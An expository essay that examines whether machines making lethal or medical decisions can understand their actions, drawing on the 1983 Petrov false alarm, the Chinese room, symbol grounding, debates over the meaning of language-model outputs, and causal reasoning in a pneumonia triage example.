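# Can a machine that makes life-and-death decisions understand what its actions mean?

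## What does it mean for a machine to understand what its actions do?

Machines now take part in decisions that can kill or save people. Missile-defence systems fire at incoming targets, driver-assistance software brakes or fails to brake, medical software ranks patients by urgency, and language models operate tools on their users' behalf. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any such system can understand what its actions do. They disagree partly because people use "understand" for predicting an outcome, for having words or internal states that are about it, for grasping why it matters, and for consciously experiencing that grasp. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because a system that responds to statistical regularities may for a long time behave exactly like one that works out consequences. Both difficulties were already present in a 1983 Soviet case, in which a computer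 classified a signal as a nuclear attack and the officer on duty disagreed.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that controlled Oko ("eye"), a new satellite system that watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Shortly after midnight, Oko's computer reported a launch from Montana. Four more followed, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that the display rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

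No missiles were in the air. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer what they call a guess at the cause. The satellite on watch viewed Montana at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up, and high clouds would then reflect sunlight toward the satellite. They suggest that the computer counted successive reflections as separate launches. If this is right, the satellite correctly detected bright infrared light from the direction of a missile base, and the mistake was to infer that missiles had produced it.

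Some of Petrov's evidence against the alarm was simply more data. The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that ground-based radar showed nothing either, although this was weaker evidence than it sounds. By Forden and colleagues' figures, radar gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so missiles a few minutes into their flight would not yet have risen into the radars' view.

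His other considerations came from outside the sensors. His briefings had described an American attack as massive, so five missiles seemed a strange way to start a nuclear war. An attack out of the blue also seemed unlikely to him, even in a tense year. He knew Oko well because his main job was to fine-tune its software, and the system had gone into service before it was fully ready. The clarity of the alert bothered him too. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could have passed them all under those circumstances.

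Petrov reported a malfunction without knowing that he was right, and in later years he put the odds at 50-50. He also told TIME (*Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War*, 2017) that he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. That reason concerns what to do when one cannot tell whether the missiles exist. Chatham House, the British policy institute, instead interprets his decision as an intuitive judgement that he may have made without being aware of any ambiguity. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate of even odds, but he gave that estimate decades later and may have remembered the night as more orderly than it was.

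The popular claim that one man prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. Podvig considers a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely". Higher command posts would also have assessed the alarm, and the most the General Staff could have done was issue a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The launch order itself would normally have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

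Petrov's understanding let him doubt the alarm in a situation for which nobody had written a rule. He had some idea of what a real attack would look like and of how far to trust the machine. A sceptic can point out that his most famous reason would fit into a line of code that marks an alarm as doubtful if the missile count is below some number. The Soviet repairs did consist of more machinery. Engineers changed the software to filter out such reflections, and another satellite began to observe the same missile fields from a different angle. But these repairs deal with a failure that someone has already identified, and Petrov knew nothing about the clouds that night. His ideas could also have misled him if the United States had chosen to begin with a small strike. A single success is little evidence of how reliable such judgement is, though Podvig describes a similar one on a larger scale.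 In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order for combat alert to about thirty Soviet command centres, and staff at all but one recognised the error and ignored it.

### From sensor to action

Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict*, distinguish between data, information and knowledge. Data are raw readings, which simple machines can act on directly, as when a depth sensor steers a torpedo. Information is data sorted according to a model of what matters. Knowledge includes an awareness of the limits of both the data and the model. In these terms, Oko turned data into information when it classified its readings as a missile strike, and Petrov knew something about how reliable that information was.

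A machine that acts on its own has to measure something, classify what it has measured, choose a response, and produce an effect in the world. How much room there is for understanding depends on how engineers build the classification and choice stages. Suppose an automatic gun guards a checkpoint, and a vehicle 120 metres away is approaching at 15 metres per second. The gun is an autonomous weapon system, which means that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human input.

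In the simplest design a trained classifier triggers the response. The camera supplies a grid of brightness values, a neural network turns the grid into a score for "hostile vehicle", and the gun fires if the score exceeds a threshold. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. One can write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters together. Engineers collect examples for which they already have the right answer, in this case pictures with the labels "hostile" and "harmless". A training program runs the pictures through the network and computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. It then works out, by calculus, how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

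θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the size of the step. After many steps, the network labels most of the examples correctly and, if training went well, similar new pictures too. No one writes down what makes a vehicle hostile. The procedure keeps whatever features lower the loss, which may be a mounted gun or the dusty road where the photographers happened to find most of the hostile vehicles.

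Consequences enter this design through the threshold. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is hostile, F the harm of firing on a harmless one, and M the harm of letting a hostile one through. On a crude reckoning, firing has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and holding fire an expected harm of pM, so firing is the lesser harm only when

p > F / (F + M)

A designer who considers the first mistake nineteen times as bad as the second will set the threshold at 19/20, or 0.95. Somebody has then thought about the deaths of innocent people, but all that remains of the thought inside the machine is the number 0.95. (The same arithmetic makes sense of Petrov's choice. At even odds one should hold back whenever a false report would do more harm than a missed attack.)

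A planner with hand-written rules instead chooses an action by what the rules predict it will bring about. Programmers give it a description of the situation, such as "vehicle at 120 metres" and "four occupants", and a rule for each action specifying when it is possible and what it changes. The rule for firing might be that the vehicle stops and the occupants die. The rule for raising a steel barrier might be that the vehicle stops and that the barrier needs five seconds. The planner computes the end state of each option, adds up penalties from a list, and picks the option with the lowest total. The vehicle is eight seconds away, so the planner raises the barrier. At 60 metres the vehicle would be only four seconds away, too close for the barrier, and the same rules could lead to gunfire. If frost has jammed the barrier and no rule covers frost, the plan fails. The planner also needs something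 to count the occupants, usually a trained classifier, and that classifier's errors carry over into the plan.

The third design uses a language model, which is a neural network that works on text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer of the network adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The basic training task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. This needs no human labels, because the right answer is already in the document. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give the kind of answer that human raters prefer and, in many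 recent models, write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Many models can also take in images, which software converts into tokens.

Developers turn such a model into an agent by putting ordinary software around it. The software supplies a description of the situation and a list of tools. When the model writes a command, the software executes it, appends the result to the text, and runs the model again. At the checkpoint, the model might write that the vehicle seems to contain a family, that firing would kill them and that the barrier would be enough, and then write the command for the barrier. The model both classifies the situation and chooses an action while producing text. The remark about the family resembles Petrov's reasoning, but the network might have produced the same command without it, and reading the text is not enough to find out.

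### What people mean by pattern-matching

A pattern-matcher, in the sense used here, chooses its outputs from regularities between past inputs and past outputs, without using any information about what those outputs will cause. The classifier at the checkpoint fits this description well, but the planner, though narrow, does not. Whether language models fit it is disputed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a common argument that, because the training task is simple, a model that has only learned to predict the next token has probably memorised patterns in its training text, and that its apparent thinking needs no other explanation. They reply that this argument misunderstands how optimisation works.

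The reply is a good one, because a training objective determines which outputs score well but not how the network produces them. Given a story in which a glass rolls off a table, a network could predict the next sentence because its parameters preserve traces of many similar sentences, or because it has acquired a world model, meaning internal information from which one could predict the effects of an action. Either would lower the loss, so a good prediction doesn't prove that the network has a world model.

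Engineers also cannot determine whether a machine understands what its actions do by reading its parameters one by one. The training program sets billions of them automatically, and the purpose of any single one is hard to identify. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 article on the use of AI in nuclear warning, concludes that people who do not know how a system reaches its assessments cannot be certain that the assessments are correct. The commission that investigated the 1983 alarm reportedly traced it to the way the software processed signals in difficult lighting. A trained network may have no comparable step that investigators could identify.

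### Four senses of "understand"

In the predictive sense, a system understands that firing will kill the people in a vehicle if it can work out what would follow from firing and from not firing, including in unfamiliar situations. One could test this by checking that it stops predicting deaths when the vehicle is empty or heavily armoured, or when the ammunition is blank. The planner gets this right in the cases its rules cover, while the classifier makes no predictions about deaths.

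For the sentence to be true in the semantic sense, something inside the system must be about those people and their deaths, and must be capable of being right or wrong about them. This is hard to establish for the planner, because it would produce the same plans if a programmer replaced "occupants dead" with "X17" throughout the code. One could argue that the symbol still refers to deaths because of its links to the cameras and the gun, or that it does so only for the programmers who read it. The philosopher John Searle pressed the second view with his Chinese room, in which a man answers in Chinese by following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him.

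Moral understanding also requires the system to grasp why the deaths matter and treat them as a reason against firing. If someone assigns a large penalty to the outcome "occupants dead", the planner will avoid killing where it can. Accuracy tests do little to settle whether acting on a number someone else entered amounts to treating a death as a reason not to fire. Felt understanding is the conscious experience of grasping that people will die, whether or not that experience changes what the system does.

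People can have one kind of understanding without another. A hired killer can predict the death perfectly well and knows what the word means, but the death doesn't matter to him. Most people have felt a solution fall into place and then found that it was wrong, so they had felt understanding without the predictive kind. Even Petrov's understanding was uneven. He saw very well why a false report would matter, but he believed that nobody could have corrected his mistake, whereas on Podvig's account several levels of command were in place to do so. The checkpoint planner has a modest amount of predictive understanding, and few people would say it has the moral or the felt kind.

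Much of the public argument about AI mixes up these senses of "understand". In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who holds that language models understand language and can have experiences as humans do, with his colleague Yann LeCun, who holds that current systems plan badly and do not understand the world. Hinton's claim is about semantic and felt understanding, while LeCun's is mostly about predictive understanding, so to some extent both could be right. Nguyen adds that some people judge understanding only by performance, some by how a system's internal states are organised, and some by whether those states connect with perception and action. He concludes that such debates often depend less on facts than on philosophical assumptions. That seems right for understanding in general, but less so for the predictive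 sense alone, because a system that still forecasts deaths when the vehicle is empty has made a factual error.

People can rely on a system because they expect it to perform well, without assuming that it has understanding or good will. Trusting it as they would trust a colleague means depending on it in the belief that it understands what its actions would do to people and is disposed to care.

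## Can a machine's internal states be about anything?

We cannot tell from the checkpoint planner's choices whether its symbol for dead occupants means anything to the machine, because it would make the same choices if the symbol were "X17". Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, which in this sense does not mean acting on purpose. Searle argued that running a program is never enough by itself to give a computer's states this property.

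### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories, including questions about things the stories left out. In one of Searle's examples, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would say that the man did not eat the hamburger, and a program with a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants could give the same answer. Some researchers held that such a machine literally understood the story. Searle called this position strong AI. He did not object to the weaker view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

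He imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room, knows no Chinese, and receives three batches of Chinese writing with a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which other shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story concerns a hamburger. One can set out the argument like this:

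1. Whatever program supposedly suffices for understanding Chinese, a person who knows no Chinese could carry it out by following rules about shapes.
2. That person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. If the person does not understand Chinese, the whole arrangement of person, rules and paper does not understand it either.
4. Therefore, carrying out a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

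Searle denied that a program alone is enough to produce thought. He still believed that machines can think, because he regarded human beings as machines of a certain kind. He also left open whether something with a quite different chemistry could think, and compared this question to asking whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll.

Defenders of the systems reply deny premise 3. They argue that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that this system can understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

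This does not quite follow. Something inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks, as when gut bacteria break down fibre that human enzymes cannot. Searle's better point is that the only reason to believe the man contains a second system that understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. He added that if processing inputs according to some program were enough, his stomach would understand things too. A defender of the systems reply can say that only some programs produce understanding, but then has to say which ones and why. Neither side has many arguments about premise 3 that the other must accept.

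### Cameras and motors

The robot reply matters more for weapons and vehicles, which have sensors and can act on what they detect. Its defenders can accept the argument's conclusion for a computer that only exchanges text. But if the computer were inside a robot that had a television camera, walked about and hammered nails, its symbols would be connected to nails and hammers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* associates this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because the two are causally connected.

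Searle first observed that the reply gives up on strong AI, since it adds relations with the outside world to the program. He then moved himself into the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but nobody has told him so. As far as he can tell, the camera has only supplied more symbols. To cover robots, then, his argument needs another premise:

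5. Connecting a program to sensors and motors gives it more symbols to process, but nothing that contributes to understanding.

Defenders of the robot reply deny this premise. Suppose a clerk replaces the computer in the automatic gun at the checkpoint. He receives sheets of brightness values, multiplies and adds them as a manual instructs, and passes the result through a slot. The gun fires if the result is above 0.95. The clerk could kill a family this way without knowing that he controlled a gun.

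The clerk plainly doesn't understand what he is doing, but the robot reply isn't about him. Whether his number has anything to do with vehicles depends on what makes it high and how the manual came to be written, whether or not he knows these things. A nerve cell in the visual system also receives only electrical and chemical signals. Searle's story shows that no one could discover the symbols' connections with the outside world by looking at the symbols from within. Premise 5 remains unproven because the story doesn't show that those connections are irrelevant to what the symbols are about.

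Still, he was right that causal connections alone are not enough for meaning. Sunlight fades the curtains in a shop window, but the curtains are not about the sun. A purely causal account also has trouble with error. If a high score at the checkpoint refers to whatever causes high scores, and school buses sometimes cause them, then it also refers to school buses, and a high score can never be mistaken. A defender of the robot reply has to explain which causal connections produce meaning, and how a state can be about a hostile vehicle when the camera is pointed at a bus.

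### A machine that looks everything up

Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be reasonable to credit it with states about the world until we learned how it worked. The philosopher Ned Block gave an example of what we might learn in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the same remark and types the next line. When the person replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines so far, and continues like this until the hour is over.

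No judge could tell the machine from an intelligent speaker within the hour, but Block thought that it had no intelligence of its own and that the judge was really admiring the programmers' intelligence. If he was right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and a test of behaviour alone can pass a machine that has no intelligence.

Nobody could build this machine. If each turn allowed only a thousand sensible continuations, a conversation of twenty turns would require a list of 10<sup>60</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block's argument still holds, because his opponents claimed that intelligence is just a capacity for the right behaviour, and one conceivable exception refutes that. But the size of the list matters when judging a real machine, because a system that responds well in far more situations than it could store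 must be using some structure that the situations share. Good behaviour is therefore evidence about a machine's internal workings. The evidence is weaker when the situations are few, since a gun that encounters only a few hundred kinds of scene could use something close to a table.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the machine's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries and never to the things the words refer to. He directed the argument at software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, as the checkpoint planner does, and he thought the problem could be solved. Engineers could ground the elementary symbols by linking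 them to records of what the sensors receive and to learned detectors for the features that distinguish categories. Other symbols could then get their meaning from combinations of these, so a machine with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" could learn "zebra" from a description.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this only connects some internal states to others. It doesn't explain what makes the sensory record about anything outside the machine, and the robot reply left much the same gap.

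The problem is especially acute for language models that learn from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, highly intelligent but with no experience of life on land, taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them usually replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her, says she has some sticks, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

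The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Current models give sensible advice about bears, presumably because people have written a lot of it, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people's messages. But the argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction. An octopus with access to a library's worth of messages might give excellent advice and, if Bender and Koller are right, still mean nothing by it.

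### How training could give a state something to be about

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can supply what the dictionary lacks. They rely on theories of representation from the philosophy of biology and cognitive science. In these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because of that information, and carrying the information is the state's function.

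The theory rests mainly on the idea of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Similarly, certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection favoured them for doing so. In an optical illusion known as Kanizsa's triangle, these cells may respond where the picture contains no edge. They have then failed to perform their function, and so they misrepresent. The theory can therefore explain error, which the purely causal view could not.

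Training is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the internal states that improve the model's score. When a model is trained to predict the next token, success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore put most weight on later training, in which human raters compare pairs of answers and the training program makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters prefer true answers to false ones, this training strengthens the internal states that help the model get facts right, and those states acquire the function of tracking them. A model that often makes mistakes can still have such states, as long as the mistakes count as failures.

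They also suggest, more tentatively, that next-token prediction alone can do this in some limited domains. People can describe one state of affairs in a huge number of ways, so a network that tracks the state of affairs can predict the descriptions with fewer parameters than a network that memorises them. Experiments on a network trained on records of the board game Othello seem to support this. In their view, the network's lack of direct contact with the things in question doesn't matter. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others.

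On this account, the defenders of the robot reply were right that connections with the world through cameras and motors matter, but only if those connections have shaped the system. In the robot SayCan, a language model breaks instructions down into simple steps, but the developers did not train the model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In newer robots, training does adjust the model according to whether its actions succeed, so the body can contribute. The theory also implies that if an untrained network happened to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one, its states would be about nothing, because nothing had selected them.

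One difficulty is that raters prefer answers they believe to be true, so training strengthens whatever states produce answers they approve of. Raters are usually right, so the history of training may not determine whether a state's function is to track the truth or the raters' opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophical worries about a state's exact content are misguided, because they regard theories of content as scientific explanations. That seems fair for research on vision, but the exact content matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether a particular alarm was false.

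Coelho Mollo and Millière also deliberately limit their claim. They think a language model's states may represent things without understanding them, just as edge-detecting cells in the cortex represent edges without understanding them.

### Words without a speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. They argue that language models cannot have these intentions, so their outputs mean nothing.

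Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally suppose that she means the equipment. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her own intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, arguing that the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages and that only a speaker's beliefs and intentions connect them with one. The speaker need not form these intentions deliberately or be able to describe them. It is enough that Sita's thought about a flying mammal led her to say the sentence.

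Hattiangadi and Schoubye find nothing like this in a language model. It receives tokens, many of which are not meaningful units, and has learned which tokens tend to follow which. Its readers supply the meaning, as they might if an ant crawling through sand happened to trace a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, but they accept that readers can gain real knowledge from it.

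Some of their evidence is weak. They argue that a model cannot distinguish the animal from the equipment because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in every context. The list that enters the network is always the same, but later layers take account of nearby words such as "baseball". They also infer from the training task that the model can have beliefs only about tokens, and Keller and Eisenmann reject this kind of inference.

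Another of their arguments is harder to dismiss. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar and word patterns as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on this community's writings would have the same parameters as one trained on ours and produce the same sentences. The parameters therefore cannot determine what the sentences mean.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree with this, since in their theory the history of a network settles what its states are about. The disagreement is over whether history can do so without a speaker who intends something. Several philosophers and linguists have proposed that a model's words inherit their reference from the community whose texts it learned from. A student who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano can read a false claim about him, repeat it, and still be talking about Peano. Hattiangadi and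 Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, their use of it no longer refers to the emperor. This is convincing for people, but whether the objection works for a model depends on whether anything inside the network marks the difference between continuing a use and starting a new one. A general description of how such networks process tokens cannot rule out that something does.

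### When a radar classifier labels an airliner "hostile"

Suppose software on a warship classifies aircraft by their speed, altitude and course on radar. Engineers trained it on records of earlier flights, each labelled "hostile" or "civilian". One day it displays "hostile" next to an airliner. Is the software mistaken about the aircraft, or are only its users mistaken?

The word on the screen is false in either case. Engineers chose it to mean what naval officers mean by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a photocopy keeps the meaning of its original, since an author with intentions wrote the original and the copier preserved the text. A fixed label seems similar enough to keep its meaning too. Their argument would apply if a language model composed the warning in its own words. Nobody would then have asserted that the airliner was hostile, and the error would lie with the officers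 who treated the text as a report. The officers could still call the sentence false on its most natural interpretation, so they would have good reason to check it.

The internal state behind the label communicates nothing, so an argument about communicative intentions does not directly apply to it. On the function-based theory, the answer depends on where the training labels came from. If the engineers labelled each flight according to what the aircraft turned out to be, training kept the state because it helped separate attackers from other aircraft. In that case, the state has failed at its function, and the classifier itself is mistaken about the airliner.

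If the engineers instead used the guesses of earlier radar operators as labels, the standard of success was agreement with those operators. If the operators were likely to have called this airliner hostile too, the state would have performed its function, and the people who took its output as information about aircraft would have made the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar doubt about CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, because its training had no clear standard of success beyond the matching. One could raise the same doubt about any classifier that learns by matching labels, even accurate ones. The doubt seems less serious where the labels record facts that someone checked, because then the training penalised the network for being wrong about aircraft, not just for disagreeing with someone.

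The state might also track something simpler. Perhaps nearly all the attackers in the records were descending towards the ship, and the network came to rely on descent. An airliner approaching a nearby airport would then produce a state that is accurate about descent, and the error would be in inferring "hostile" from "descending". If Forden and colleagues guessed correctly, the false alarm of 1983 was this kind of error. What the state is about matters in practice, because an engineer who finds that it tracks descent can expect a false alarm from every airliner that comes in to land on the same course.

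So a classifier can be mistaken in the same modest way as a cell in the visual cortex. That is enough for its states to be about aircraft, but it would be an exaggeration to say the classifier understands what an airliner is or what happens to the passengers if the ship fires.

### Does understanding have to be felt?

Searle also ties understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject this link can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, and that a robot could be conscious without understanding any language. The Chinese room probably owes some of its appeal to the link, because readers imagine themselves in the room and notice that the familiar experience of following a story is missing. If understanding can occur without that experience, the missing experience is weaker evidence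 against understanding than it seems.

Everyday cases suggest that understanding doesn't require conscious experience. A driver who is thinking about dinner may brake when a passenger says "stop", with no noticeable experience of grasping the word, and it would be odd to deny that she understood it. In later work Searle answered such cases by arguing that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. The driver could turn her attention to the word, whereas on his view a computer has no attention to direct. This preserves the link between understanding and consciousness, but by adding a condition that someone who doubts the link has no obvious reason to accept.

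If Searle were right, tests of behaviour could never establish that a machine understands, since a machine without experience might pass them all. A law that allowed only machines with understanding to use lethal force would then amount to a ban, unless regulators had a reliable way of detecting consciousness. His view would have much less bearing on accidents, because two guns that predict the same deaths and make the same choices are equally dangerous, even if only one of them has experiences. Experience could also change behaviour, for instance by making a machine hesitate before it kills, but engineers could then test for the hesitation. They could not assume that a conscious machine would judge well, since felt understanding can occur without the ability to predict what an action will do.

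A conscious machine might also suffer, and its owners would then have to justify how they treated it as well as what it did to others. Whether a machine without experience could grasp why a death matters depends on what moral understanding requires.

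## How does predicting consequences differ from matching patterns?

A classifier can represent patients or aircraft accurately and still contain no information about how its output will affect them. This matters mainly when somebody acts on the predictions. The best-known example is a 1990s study of pneumonia patients.

### The asthma patients

*An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared several ways of estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, this looked like a mistake.

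Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained the rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule therefore described the records correctly. The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect the network for other patterns like it.

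Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 pneumonia patients and wants to free 200 beds by treating the safest patients at home. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column contains information that is not in the records.

| Patients (invented numbers) | Treatment in the records | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all of them went home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with asthma | Intensive care | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |
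| 1,800 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 198 (11%) | 234 (13%) |

A program that learns from these records will correctly predict that 5 per cent of the asthma patients die and 11 per cent of the others. It will also pass the usual test of predicting outcomes in records that engineers held back during training. If the hospital then sends home the 200 patients with the lowest predicted risk, it sends home everyone with asthma, and 50 of them die instead of 10. If it had sent home 200 of the other patients, about 26 would have died instead of 22. The program learned a real association, but the asthma patients' low death rate depended on treatment that they lost when the hospital sent them home.

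More records of the same kind would not show how asthma patients do at home, because no asthma patient in them went home. Another hospital could have exactly the same records even if its asthma patients would do well at home. The missing information has to come from a trial, from a hospital that sends some asthma patients home, or from knowledge of what asthma does to the lungs.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

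Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what one can expect of Y after observing X, written P(Y | X). The second, intervention, covers what would happen to Y if someone set X by acting on it, written P(Y | do(X)). When an ambulance is outside a house, someone inside is more likely to be ill, so P(ill | ambulance) is high. Parking an ambulance there doesn't make anyone ill, so P(ill | do(ambulance)) is no higher than P(ill).

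In the hospital, let A stand for whether a patient has asthma, T for the treatment and D for death. If nothing else matters, the probability of any combination in the records is

P(A, T, D) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(D | A, T)

The middle factor describes the doctors' habit of choosing a treatment according to whether the patient has asthma. This habit no longer applies when the hospital sends everyone home, so we delete P(T | A), set T to "home" and leave the other factors alone. For an asthma patient, the program computed P(death | asthma), which is 0.05, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is 0.25. The two kinds of probability are equal when treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects survival, which a randomised trial achieves by assigning treatments at random.

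Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a woman who died at home would have lived if the hospital had admitted her. Accident investigators often ask such questions, but even a perfect trial may not be enough to answer them. Suppose half the patients kept at home survive, and so do half of those admitted to hospital. Perhaps admission makes no difference to anyone, or perhaps it saves everyone who would have died at home and kills everyone who would have lived. The trial results would be the same either way, but the woman would still have died in the first case and would have survived in the second.

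Predictive understanding requires answers at the level of intervention because it concerns the effects of possible actions. A machine does not strictly need counterfactuals to choose an action, though they help it learn from a bad one.

Pearl's levels classify questions, so they do not directly settle which machines are pattern-matchers. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and separates passive models, which learn regularities over time from observations, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Language models are hard to classify this way. They train on text that they did not influence, but the text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened next, including reports of medical trials. A network could learn from these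 descriptions that sending asthma patients home is dangerous. Passive training therefore doesn't rule out knowledge of interventions, but it takes experiments to find out whether trained networks have acquired any.

### When good performance requires a causal model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves less than its title suggests, so it can't replace experiments in showing whether a machine that performs well predicts consequences. Its "model" is just a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state of the system, and a rule that assigns the same action to every state can qualify.

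*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent's choices can reveal the causal structure of its environment. The environment is a network of variables, some of which influence others. The agent sees some of the variables and makes a decision, and the outcome receives a score. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. Interventions then shift the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value or adding noise to it. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. If it chooses optimally under every such shift and every random mixture of them, one can reconstruct from its choices the complete causal network behind the score, including variables the agent never sees. This holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities balance in very special ways. If the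 agent has a small regret, one can reconstruct an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

A made-up example shows how an agent's choices can reveal information about a cause. An agent decides whether to reserve an intensive-care bed for a patient. It loses 1 point if it reserves a bed and 10 points if the patient deteriorates without one. Let p be the unknown probability that a certain infection makes a patient deteriorate. In a simulation, researchers give the patient this infection with probability q and otherwise keep the patient stable. The chance of deterioration is then qp, so the expected loss without a bed is 10qp points, and an optimal agent reserves one whenever this is greater than 1. If the researchers raise q from zero and the agent starts to reserve beds at q = 0.25, then p must be 0.4. The agent never states this probability, but it could not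 switch at the right point for every infection without equivalent information.

Richens and Everitt also give a medical example. A doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot experiment on them, so to make good decisions she needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical program that could match her in every such ward would need the same information. They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", and by understanding they mean a causal model of the system. In the terms used here, having such a model is at most predictive understanding.

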